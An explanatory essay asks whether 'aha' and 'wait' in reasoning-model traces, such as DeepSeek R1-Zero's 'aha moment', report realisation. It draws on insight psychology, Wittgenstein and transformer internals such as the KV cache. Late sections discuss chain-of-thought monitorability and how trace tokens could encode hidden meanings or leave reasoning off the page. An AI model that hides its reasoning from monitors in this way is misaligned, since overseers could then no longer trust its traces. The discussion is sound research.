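# Why "aha" in a language model's reasoning may not mean what it means when a person says it

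## What is the argument, and what prompted it?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer a question. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words, and much of it reads like a person thinking aloud, with phrases such as "hmm", "wait", "let me check that" and occasionally "aha". When a person says "aha" halfway through a problem, listeners assume that the person has just realised something. Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about whether the word indicates anything similar when a model writes it. One argument for doubt is that each piece of a word comes from a separate run of the network, and that the network has no inner state in which a sudden realisation could happen.

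### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model R1-Zero and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It then applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without first showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

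During that training, an intermediate version of the model tried to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squared both sides, squared again, and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A little further on, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposed going over the steps again and went back to the original equation.

DeepSeek described the passage as evidence that the model had learned to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its first approach, and that the right incentives had been enough to produce this without anyone teaching it. In a caption, DeepSeek wrote that the episode shows "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". The passage itself is less impressive. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, and the lines printed after it start by squaring both sides, just as before.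 The excerpt ends without an answer, so readers can't tell whether any new idea followed.

In DeepSeek's account, "aha moment" also refers both to some words in one trace and to a stage of training at which the model supposedly learned to reconsider its work. A model can learn to reconsider its work without using those words. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication by Xie and colleagues in which a model developed elaborate self-correction during training but never used the "wait, that's an aha moment" tone.

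DeepSeek's evidence about the course of training came from counting words. Three experts listed ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the total count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the training run. The list also included "but" and "however", which turn up in any argued prose. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. Nature published a version of the work on 17 September 2025 as Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

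### How a model writes, and what the training rewards

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce the next token, the network takes in its context, which is the question and everything it has written so far. It computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer, and finishes with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One such run of the network is called a forward pass. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again.

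After R1-Zero had written "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an", a forward pass over the question and all the working so far gave some probability to "aha" and some to other continuations, and "aha" was picked. The next pass took in the same text with "aha" added. (In practice, the software stores some results from earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.) The network's parameters, the numbers set by training, stayed the same throughout.

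Reinforcement learning changes those parameters. For each question, DeepSeek had the model write a group of responses. A rule-based program then scored each one. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known answer, and in programming it ran the code against tests. DeepSeek also rewarded format, that is, putting the working between a pair of markers labelled "think". If rᵢ is the reward of response i, its "advantage" is

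Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the model writes sixteen responses, four of them correct, and a correct answer scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. A "wait" that led nowhere therefore gets the full positive advantage if the final answer happened to be right, and a "wait" that caught a real mistake gets a negative one if the model slipped up later. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* likened this trial and error to a person completing a puzzle, but a person can see whether each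 piece fits, while this training scores only the final answer. Over many thousands of samples, training favours whatever wording tends to accompany correct answers, whether or not that wording accurately describes anything inside the model.

### The same words before any reinforcement learning

*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 7 February 2025) challenged DeepSeek's account of training within weeks. The researchers made a simple check that DeepSeek had not described, looking at what base models write before reinforcement learning starts. They gave several base models 500 competition-style mathematics questions, sampling eight responses to each question at ten levels of randomness. Models from the Qwen family, one from Microsoft and an older DeepSeek model all produced phrases such as "recheck", "let's try again" and "let's think again". Meta's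 Llama-3.1-8B produced none. The researchers did not count "wait", because a base model may write it when it is rambling rather than reconsidering.

Much of the reflection was also useless. Some of it confirmed a correct answer or fixed a wrong one, but some introduced an error into a correct answer, and some repeated itself without reaching an answer. In the smallest Qwen mathematics model, most reflective phrases occurred in responses with wrong final answers. Liu and colleagues called the unhelpful kind "superficial self-reflection". In their view, reinforcement learning mostly makes the model's existing reflection effective.

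None of those models was DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was trained. The same group tested that model in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, released in March 2025, and found that it also wrote reflective passages without any reinforcement learning. On a trigonometry problem it wrote "Aha! I can use this", and a little later "This looks messy". On a question about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

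The stage direction "awkward silence" is hard to read as anything except imitation, since people type it between asterisks in online chat and no silence took place inside the network. Base models learn from human writing, which includes people working through problems and catching their own mistakes, and a model that predicts such text well will write "aha" where people would. The vocabulary also differs between model families. Liu and colleagues found "re-evaluate" and "re-examine" in the Qwen models but not in the DeepSeek ones, and attributed the difference to each family's training data.

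They also offered an explanation for part of the growth in length that DeepSeek took as a sign of deepening thought. DeepSeek's training formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, and wrong answers tend to get longer as a result. Correct responses also grew, from an average of about 620 characters in the base model to nearly 5,000 in R1-Zero. If DeepSeek counted the total number of reflective words, an eightfold growth in length could account for a five- to sevenfold rise in that count, even if the model reflected no more per sentence. The rise of "wait" from almost absent to common is harder to explain by length.

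Reflection did not reliably come with better answers either. The group took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that included reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

The fullest evidence on where "wait" comes from is *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), which traced the word through the training histories of openly released models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs from base models that hardly ever used "wait", accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs the word stayed below one occurrence in 20,000 tokens. When developers instead trained such base models on reasoning traces written by other models, 13 of 14 began using the word. In OLMo-3, whose makers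 have released checkpoints from every stage, "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per thousand tokens during a late phase of pretraining that included such traces. Reinforcement learning then raised it from 4.9 to 12.4.

Kou and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to open sentences with "Wait" about 7.5 times per thousand tokens, then trained it to give correct answers. After 400 steps, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. They did not test R1-Zero, which is about twenty times the size of their largest model, at 32 billion parameters. Still, the pattern fits what Liu and colleagues saw in DeepSeek's base model, where the word was already present before reinforcement learning made it common.

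This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning created the "aha moment" more than it weakens the idea that the words carry information. People also learn to say "aha" by hearing others say it, and they can still mean it. Kou and colleagues found some evidence that a model uses such words appropriately. They planted an arithmetic error in a correct piece of working and had OLMo-3 continue it. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of the cases with an error and 19.9% of those without. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model therefore does not use the word at random. Showing that it learned the words by imitation leaves open whether they mean what they would mean from a person. The argument that tries to settle that question starts from how the network runs, regardless of where the words came from.

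### The argument from the next forward pass

That argument comes from a group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati. It appeared in a preprint in April 2025 and then at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, take DeepSeek's "aha" as a leading example of how people misread traces. They give it only a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

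1. When a person says "aha", the word marks a sudden change in that person's internal state.
2. A language model has no internal state of that kind.
3. The forward pass after "aha" differs from the forward pass before it only in that the context now contains one more token.
4. So nobody is entitled to read "aha" in a reasoning trace as the report of a sudden realisation.

The point about the single extra token nearly restates how these models generate text, which Liu and colleagues describe in symbols. If q is the question and o₁, o₂, … are the tokens the model writes, the state at step t is sₜ = (q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁), and the next state is sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, oₜ). In this notation, the state is the text so far, and each step adds one token.

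The argument depends more on the claim that a model lacks the relevant internal state, which the paper does not defend separately. Presumably the single extra token is meant to support this claim. If one token is all that a pass hands on to the next, the model has no lasting internal state for a realisation to change. Whether that follows depends on what sort of state a person's "aha" marks, and on what the network keeps or rebuilds between passes. A critic can accept what the paper says about the extra token and still reject the conclusion on either ground.

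Kambhampati and colleagues call the human reading of "aha" "unwarranted", which is weaker than calling it false. But if models really lack any state of the right kind, the reading is false, and no further evidence about a particular model could change that. This makes the argument unusual in a field that mostly argues from experiments. It would apply equally to "wait" and "I realise", and to a much more capable model as long as that model still wrote one token at a time in this way.

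The argument about "aha" is separate from the paper's main thesis, though readers can easily confuse the two. The main thesis, which is supported by experiments, is that reasoning traces have no meaning that a user can depend on. In some of these experiments, small models trained to find paths through mazes did well even when their training traces belonged to other mazes. In question-answering tasks, the researchers fine-tuned models on incorrect working paired with correct answers, and these models outperformed others trained on correct working. In another study, people who saw a trace or a summary of one became more likely to accept the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

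Either claim could be true without the other. Something abrupt might happen inside the network around the word "aha" even if the trace is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. The trace might also be sound mathematics, with each line following from the last, even if no moment of realisation occurred.

Kambhampati and colleagues limit their main thesis in several ways. They accept as "beyond dispute" that writing a trace improves performance. They claim only that traces need not have an interpretable meaning, and that where a trace does make sense to a reader, this may be an accident of the human-written text in the training data. Their doubts concern what end users can learn from reading a trace, and they exempt research into why the tokens help the model. They also exclude the polished summaries that some companies show in place of the raw trace, and the commands that a model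 sends to outside tools, which the tool must be able to interpret. They say their main argument is about whether the trace leads logically to the solution, and they decline to discuss whether models reason as humans do. The "aha" passage fits a little awkwardly with that last disclaimer, since it depends on comparing the model's inner workings with a person's.

Public versions of the case have been blunter. *Wait a minute!*, The Decoder's news report on the preprint, describes words like "aha" and "hmm" as just statistically likely continuations, and in it Kambhampati compares reading a trace to reading a Rorschach blot. On its summary page, the group asks researchers to challenge "Aha moment" narratives. But every token a language model writes is a likely continuation, including the tokens of a correct proof, so that fact alone settles little.

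### An older warning about names

The paper places itself in a tradition that goes back to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that programmers fooled themselves by naming parts of their programs after mental abilities. In a passage reproduced in the blog note *wishful mnemonics* (2023), his example is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". Until the researcher shows that the loop understands something, he is begging the question. McDermott's remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes a similar test, in which a program's label "STATE-OF-MIND" becomes "G1073" and the program looks much less clever.

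The warning fits DeepSeek's "think" markers very well. DeepSeek chose that label, and its instructions to the model described an assistant who "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind". The label shows where the model's working goes, but it isn't evidence that the working is thinking.

"Aha" is a harder case because the model produced the word after training on text in which people use it, and no programmer assigned it as a label. McDermott's test also doesn't fully apply. Renaming a loop doesn't change how a program runs, but a token in a reasoning trace becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, so replacing "wait" with "G0034" may change what the model writes next.

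## What does "aha" report when a person says it?

The argument starts from the claim that when a person says "aha", the word marks a sudden change in their internal state. Psychologists have been testing this claim since the 1980s. Their results support some of it but leave open what exactly changes and how suddenly.

### Getting warmer

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people how close they felt to a solution while they were still looking for it. Every 15 seconds, participants marked a point on a three-centimetre line that ran from "cold" to "hot". Some of the problems were algebra exercises from a high-school textbook. Others were what psychologists call insight problems, on which a solver typically gets nowhere until one idea settles the matter. In one of these, water lilies on a lake double in area every 24 hours and cover the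 whole lake after 60 days, and the solver has to say on which day they cover half of it. (The answer is day 59.)

On the algebra problems, the marks moved gradually towards "hot" during the last minute before a correct answer. On the insight problems, they moved much less until people found the answer. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, ratings rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale in 78% of the correctly solved cases. Ratings tended to rise more gradually before wrong answers, so a steady feeling of getting warmer was, if anything, a sign that the answer would be wrong.

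Participants also couldn't tell in advance which insight problems they would solve. Before starting, they ranked five problems by how likely they were to solve each one within four minutes. For algebra, the rankings correlated with the results at 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For insight problems the correlation was 0.08, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of participants who solved a given insight problem predicted whether any one of them would solve it far better (0.77) than that person's own ranking did.

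These results are averages, and the two sets of ratings overlapped considerably. Because the readings were 15 seconds apart, a rise that took ten seconds could also look like a jump. And Metcalfe and Wiebe sorted solutions by type of problem, without asking whether the solver had felt an "aha". Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, found that people also report the feeling on problems that supposedly don't require insight. When experimenters had people work out magic tricks and say which solutions had come by insight, the warmth ratings for those solutions did not differ from the ratings for the rest. A flat line followed by a jump is therefore common, but it isn't a reliable sign of an "aha".

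### What changes in the brain

In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* (2004), Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues avoided the sorting problem by using one kind of puzzle and letting the solvers classify their own solutions. Participants saw three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and looked for a fourth that forms a compound with each ("apple"). They pressed a button when they had it, gave their answer, and then indicated whether it had come with insight, which the researchers had described as the answer arriving all at once and feeling obviously right. Participants reported insight for a little over half of their solutions. Solutions with and without insight took about equally long, roughly ten seconds, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the results.

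Nineteen participants wore scalp electrodes, which time brain activity precisely. When they solved a puzzle with insight, a burst of fast electrical activity began over the right temporal lobe about 0.3 seconds before they pressed the button. No such burst preceded the other solutions. MRI scans of a separate group pointed to the same region. A slower rhythm at the back of the head was also stronger for insight solutions, from about 1.4 to 0.4 seconds before the press. Jung-Beeman and colleagues suggested that the brain was damping visual input while a weak idea gained strength. They had not predicted this effect, so their explanation of it is more tentative.

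Most important here, something differed inside the solver before the solver did anything to announce it. It is less clear whether the right temporal activity helps produce insights. *Illumination Onset*, a theoretical paper, cites an experiment in which rhythmic stimulation over that area increased the number of insight solutions. *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* reports that a weak steady current had no significant effect.

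A burst of activity also reveals little about what has changed. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) studied this in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*. In a scanner, 31 participants viewed pictures of everyday objects, such as a dog or a doorknob, reduced to black and white patches. The objects are hard to make out at first but obvious once recognised. Participants pressed a button when they recognised the object, then rated how sudden and how pleasant the recognition was, and how certain they were. The researchers added the three ratings into one insight score.

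They then compared the pattern of activity half a second after the picture appeared with the pattern at the button press. In two regions of the visual cortex, the pattern changed more when the insight score was higher. To test whether the change reflected the object's meaning, they used two artificial neural networks, one trained on images and one on text, to estimate how similar the hidden objects were to one another. After recognition, the similarities among the brain patterns matched those estimates better than before, and the improvement was greater for strong insights. The effects were small. Recognising a picture in three or four seconds is also very different from reconsidering a line of algebra, and Becker and colleagues say their result needs testing on more complex tasks.

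Participants also had roughly twice the odds of remembering a solution about five days later if it had come with a strong insight rather than a weak one.

### A sudden change, or one suddenly noticed?

Becker and colleagues had only one pattern from the start of the trial and another from the end, so they couldn't tell whether the change between them took a twentieth of a second or three seconds. They leave the question open, but point to earlier work in which activity in this part of the brain rose in step with awareness of the object, which suggests a continuous process.

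Evidence from word puzzles is mixed on whether a solution builds up before a person is aware of it. Jung-Beeman and colleagues describe experiments in which people still stuck on a puzzle read its solution faster than they read an unrelated word, so the answer must have been partly active before they knew they had it. But the same paper cites analyses of anagram solving in which people seemed to go straight from little or no information to the full answer.

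If "apple" gains strength over eight seconds but the solver becomes aware of it only when it passes some threshold, the solver would honestly say that the answer came from nowhere. Jung-Beeman and colleagues favour this kind of account, in which the burst at 0.3 seconds marks the moment unconscious work becomes conscious.

The premise about people is therefore well supported if "internal state" covers what a person is aware of and can use. Nobody has established that the underlying processing itself jumps. A critic who demands an abrupt jump in a language model's underlying computation before accepting that its "aha" means anything therefore demands more than psychologists have found in people.

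### How often the feeling is right

People tend to trust their insights, and on many puzzles they have reason to. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) ran four experiments in which people solved timed puzzles and reported whether they had reached each answer by insight or by working it out. On word puzzles, 94% of the insight answers were correct, against 78% of the worked-out answers, according to a university press release by Otto, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*. On visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%.

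The feeling of insight may accompany correct answers partly because people who are guessing don't have it. Salvi and colleagues propose that an insight arrives whole or not at all, so someone still waiting for one at the deadline tends to give no answer, while someone working step by step can guess from unfinished work. In line with this, step-by-step solvers' failures included relatively more wrong answers and fewer timeouts.

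The feeling's reliability depends heavily on the task. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports that, on three-word puzzles with more than 400 participants, an average of 63% of insight answers were correct, compared with 38% of analytic ones. On a related kind of puzzle, the averages fell to 38% and 19%, so most of the insight answers were wrong. *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2022) notes that one group of researchers could not reproduce the accuracy advantage for insight answers on visuo-spatial puzzles.

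Experimenters can also deliberately produce the feeling for wrong answers. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022), 150 students studied lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved anagrams. One was "endanger", scrambled to look as much as possible like "gardener". Students reported an "aha" with a wrong answer on 37% of these trick anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the ordinary ones. The false insights felt only slightly less intense than the true ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A second experiment showed that the trick needed both the related words and the misleading arrangement of letters. In a follow-up study, *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023), detailed warnings about the trick reduced the false insights but did not eliminate them.

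An "aha" can even make a claim seem truer to someone who never worked out whether it was true. In *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020), 300 people judged statements accompanied by an anagram. They rated a statement as truer when they had solved its anagram, even if the statement was false, and the effect was strongest when the anagram had given them an "aha". *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) repeated this with claims that nobody can settle, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. People rated claims that came with an "aha" about 7.2 out of 12 for truth, and the rest about 6.4.

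That comparison alone has a weakness, because people who already agreed with a claim might have found its missing word more easily. But in a further experiment, the effect disappeared when participants solved the anagram and then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. Their ratings averaged 5.98, almost the same as the 5.97 from people who judged each claim first and then solved an anagram from a different claim. People who solved the anagram within the claim averaged 6.94.

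A person's "aha" therefore indicates that an idea has suddenly made sense to them, but the idea may still be wrong. Even if a model often gave wrong answers after "aha", that alone would not distinguish it from people.

### What people know about the causes

People are even worse at explaining where their insights came from. The classic case against trusting such explanations is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

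Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment on insight that Norman Maier had published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and brushed against a cord so that it swayed. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most did not mention the swaying cord when Maier asked how the idea had come to them. Some said it had just dawned on them, and one, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

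*Where Does Eureka Come From?* reports a related modern result. Hints that participants could not report having seen made the participants more likely to describe a correct solution as an insight. Not knowing what prompted a solution seems to be part of what makes it feel like an insight.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often say what they are thinking or feeling, but argued that people lack access to the processes that produced it, so they supply a plausible theory instead. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that reports are far more trustworthy when people give them during a task, about whatever they are attending to at that moment, than when they explain themselves afterwards. "Aha" is a report of the more trustworthy kind, because it comes at once and offers no explanation. If the person says "Aha, I should have squared both sides because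 the root was hiding a constraint", the part after "because" is an explanation, so a listener has less reason to believe it.

### The word in conversation

People use words like "aha" to do things in conversation as well as to label an experience. In *A change-of-state token and aspects of its sequential placement* (1984), the sociologist John Heritage studied one such word, "oh", in recordings of ordinary talk. Speakers say "oh" after hearing news or the answer to a question, to propose that their knowledge or awareness has just changed.

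The absence of "oh" can also be informative. A traveller who asks when the train leaves may say "oh" to the answer. A teacher who asks a pupil for the capital of France doesn't say "oh" to "Paris", because the teacher already knew the answer. If the teacher did say it, the pupil would suspect that the answer was wrong or surprising.

Heritage wrote that the speaker "proposes" a change, and the verb matters because the change may not have happened. A polite guest can say "oh!" to a story heard twice before, presenting themselves as newly informed, and the conversation moves on without anyone checking. "Aha" appears to work in a similar way, but it also suggests that the speaker has found something out. Even between people, then, someone can say the word when no change has happened, but listeners rely on it because one usually has.

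### "Now I can go on"

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a deeper difficulty for the premise in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, sections 151–155 and 179–184). In his example, one person writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and tries to work out the rule. Suddenly the watcher exclaims, "Now I can go on!" Wittgenstein asks what happened at that moment.

Several things might have happened. The watcher may have been trying out formulas and hit on n² + n − 1, which gives every number so far, or may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Someone else may just think "I know that series", or continue it without thinking anything in particular. The person has understood in each case, but no single inner event is common to them all. None of these events is enough for understanding either, since the formula could come to mind in someone who had no idea how to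 use it.

Wittgenstein concluded that "Now I can go on" does not describe an inner process. In section 180 he compares it to a signal, and says that we judge whether a person used it rightly by what the person does next. The circumstances also matter, such as the person having learned algebra and used such formulas before. In section 184 someone trying to recall a tune suddenly says "Now I know it!" The whole tune can hardly have run through the person's head in that instant, but if the person then sings it, the exclamation was justified.

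Wittgenstein's view is compatible with the brain recordings. He allowed that a special experience may accompany sudden understanding, and denied only that the experience makes the words correct. If the watcher cries "Now I can go on!" but can't produce the next number, a burst of activity over the right temporal lobe won't show that the watcher had understood. We would still say the watcher understood if they wrote 41, 55, 71 without feeling anything.

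If Wittgenstein is right, the argument about language models starts from a false premise, because a person's "aha" does not get its meaning from an inner event that a model might lack. A model's "aha" can still be unjustified, and R1-Zero's "aha moment" is unproven by the same standard because the published excerpt stops before any answer.

### What a fair comparison must look for

Few people would be satisfied with Wittgenstein's standard alone, because someone who hears "aha" usually assumes that something has just happened in the speaker. Researchers can examine the parts of that assumption separately. *Deconstructing Insight* (Sandkühler and Bhattacharya, 2008) did this for the stages of human problem solving, looking for separate electrical correlates of being stuck, restructuring the problem, understanding it more deeply, and feeling that the solution was sudden. For the word itself,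 five things need checking.

1. Something changes suddenly. In people this is well supported for what they are aware of, and unsettled for the processing underneath.
2. The change comes before the word. The brain recordings support this for a button press, which stands in for the word. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks quote Einstein's recollection that a thought came first and that he might "try to express it in words afterwards".
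3. The change causes the word. Timing alone can't establish this, because habit or politeness can also produce an "aha". The direct test is to block the change and see whether the word still appears, which is hard to do with a person.
4. The change lasts after the word. People remember insights days later, and Wittgenstein's watcher has to be able to continue the series. A change that vanished as soon as the speaker had announced it would hardly count as realising something.
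5. The person feels it, typically as pleasure and certainty. This belongs to the ordinary human case, but "aha" could be informative without it: a listener who wants to know whether the speaker's approach to the problem has changed needs only the other four.

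## What carries over inside a transformer from one token to the next?

The argument against "aha" depends on a language model having no internal state that a realisation could change. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that consecutive forward passes differ by a single token. But nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that computes many numbers at every token and reuses them when it processes later tokens. From the same mechanism, some writers conclude that only the text carries over, while others conclude that a model has extensive access to its own past.

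### From "an" to "aha"

After writing "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an", R1-Zero has to choose the next token. For simplicity, each word here counts as one token. The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the context, then runs these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all the updates. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

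Every layer makes two updates. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes them, attention blocks move information between positions, and MLP blocks process information within a position. If h is the residual stream at one position, a layer does the following (leaving out some rescaling):

h′ = h + attention(h, streams at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

For the attention step, the layer multiplies h by three tables of numbers fixed in training, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. The query at "an" affects which earlier positions "an" draws on. The key at "Wait" affects which later queries match it, and the value at "Wait" is what those later positions receive. The layer scores position j for position p as

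score(p, j) = (query at p · key at j) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer averages the values using those weights. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two-thirds of the average comes from the best match. Each layer runs several of these operations side by side, called attention heads, and combines their results into one update.

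After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at "an" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks "aha" and adds it to the context.

The software also keeps the keys and values that each layer computed at each position. With this store, called the KV cache, the next pass only has to run the new position through the layers. "Aha" starts as the vector for that word. Each layer compares its query with the stored keys of "That's", "an" and the other tokens, and uses the results to mix their values into the vector. After the last layer, the network produces probabilities for the token after "aha", and the software picks "moment".

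### The last layer's results

Attention at a given layer reads only that layer's keys and values, which the model computes from the residual stream as it enters the layer. A later position therefore can't read everything the model computed at "an".

Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta, has 32 layers. Suppose that at "an", layer 20 detects that squaring both sides has introduced a false solution. This result first affects the keys and values at layer 21. When the model processes "aha", layers 1 to 20 run without the result. Layer 21 can fetch it, leaving eleven more layers to build on it.

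There is no layer above layer 32, so no later position can use its output. The network uses that output only to assign probabilities to possible next tokens. Whatever layer 32 adds at "an" can therefore affect the rest of the trace only through the token the software picks.

The blog post *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, compares each layer's keys and values to a block of memory with one cell per token. For every new token, the network must go through the blocks in order, writing to each and reading from it once. Early blocks contain lightly processed results that many later layers can still use, while late blocks contain the results of much more computation, but few layers remain to use them.

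Layer 1 at "aha" can't use the result of layer 32 at "an", even though that result is already in memory when the pass for "aha" begins. This restriction makes training much faster. Training texts already exist in full, so software can run layer 1 on every position of a text at once, then layer 2 on every position, and so on. If layer 1 at "aha" needed the layer 32 result from "an", the software would have to finish each position before starting the next. The calculation is the same whether the software runs the positions together or one at a time.

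The restriction also limits how many steps a model can take without writing anything down. Information that travels through keys and values can only move up the layers, so in Llama it passes through at most 32 of them, however many tokens the model processes. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token enters at layer 1 again. If a problem takes 300 steps that each depend on the one before, and a layer can do one step, Llama needs at least ten passes linked by written tokens.

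*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a transformer must pass through the written trace, but that other relevant reasoning may never appear there. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that replacing the trace with filler tokens or a restatement of the question lowers accuracy to the ceiling for a model without a chain of thought, or to chance on the most serial tasks.

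### The tokens as the only state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, treat the written tokens as the whole of what a model carries forward. They describe the network as a function M that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one more:

S₀ = the user's input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The symbol ⊕ means "attach to the end", so this is the same growing text that Liu and colleagues put into symbols. M receives only this sequence, so Levy and colleagues call the tokens the "sole carrier" of information between passes. Activations exist only during a pass, and the next pass recreates them exactly. Levy and colleagues don't count the KV cache as another carrier, because the network could recompute everything in it from the tokens.

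They illustrate this with a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person could still solve a long problem by writing down intermediate results. But an observer reading the board could misunderstand how the person solved it, because the person might do several calculations in their head and write only the last result, or use private abbreviations.

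Levy and colleagues use a calculation to show how this could happen. The Catalan numbers, which come up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each one from those before it. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes out 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on the way to 42 needs those numbers, but the list doesn't show the multiplications and additions. Another program could add 10 to each intermediate number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and reach the same answer.

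In the same way, Levy and colleagues suggest, "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something other than reconsidering. The example shows only that such a code is possible. They also note that pretraining on human text may incline models to use words roughly as people do, which is a reason to expect something closer to ordinary meaning. The recursion specifies where the tokens go but not what they mean, so it can't show which reading is right.

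### Rebuilding the cache

The claim about the cache is more precise and can be proved. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream by fixed operations. The layer rescales the stream, multiplies it by a learned table and, for keys, applies a rotation that depends only on the token's position. Repeating these operations on the same residual stream always gives the same keys and values.

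The stream entering layer 1 is just the starting vector for each token. The tokens therefore determine the keys and values of layer 1, which determine the stream entering layer 2, and so on to the top. In the notation of information theory,

H(cache | tokens, parameters) = 0

which means that someone who knows the tokens and the parameters has no uncertainty left about the contents of the cache.

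Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, including a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek's R1. Each model explained why the sky is blue, always choosing the most probable token. The software used the cache as normal in one run, then kept no cache in the other and processed the entire text again at every step. Each model produced the same 30 tokens in both runs. The runs without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

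In another test, they gave a model the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual streams partway through with those from "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra", whichever layer they swapped at. This follows almost by definition, because the layers above the swap receive no other input, but it shows how completely the streams at one layer determine what comes next.

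Thirty tokens is very short compared with a reasoning trace of thousands, and all six models are much smaller than R1-Zero. Qasim and colleagues also did not test models that, like R1-Zero, send each token through only part of the network. However, the derivation doesn't depend on size, and the same principle holds for any design that computes the cache from the tokens using fixed operations.

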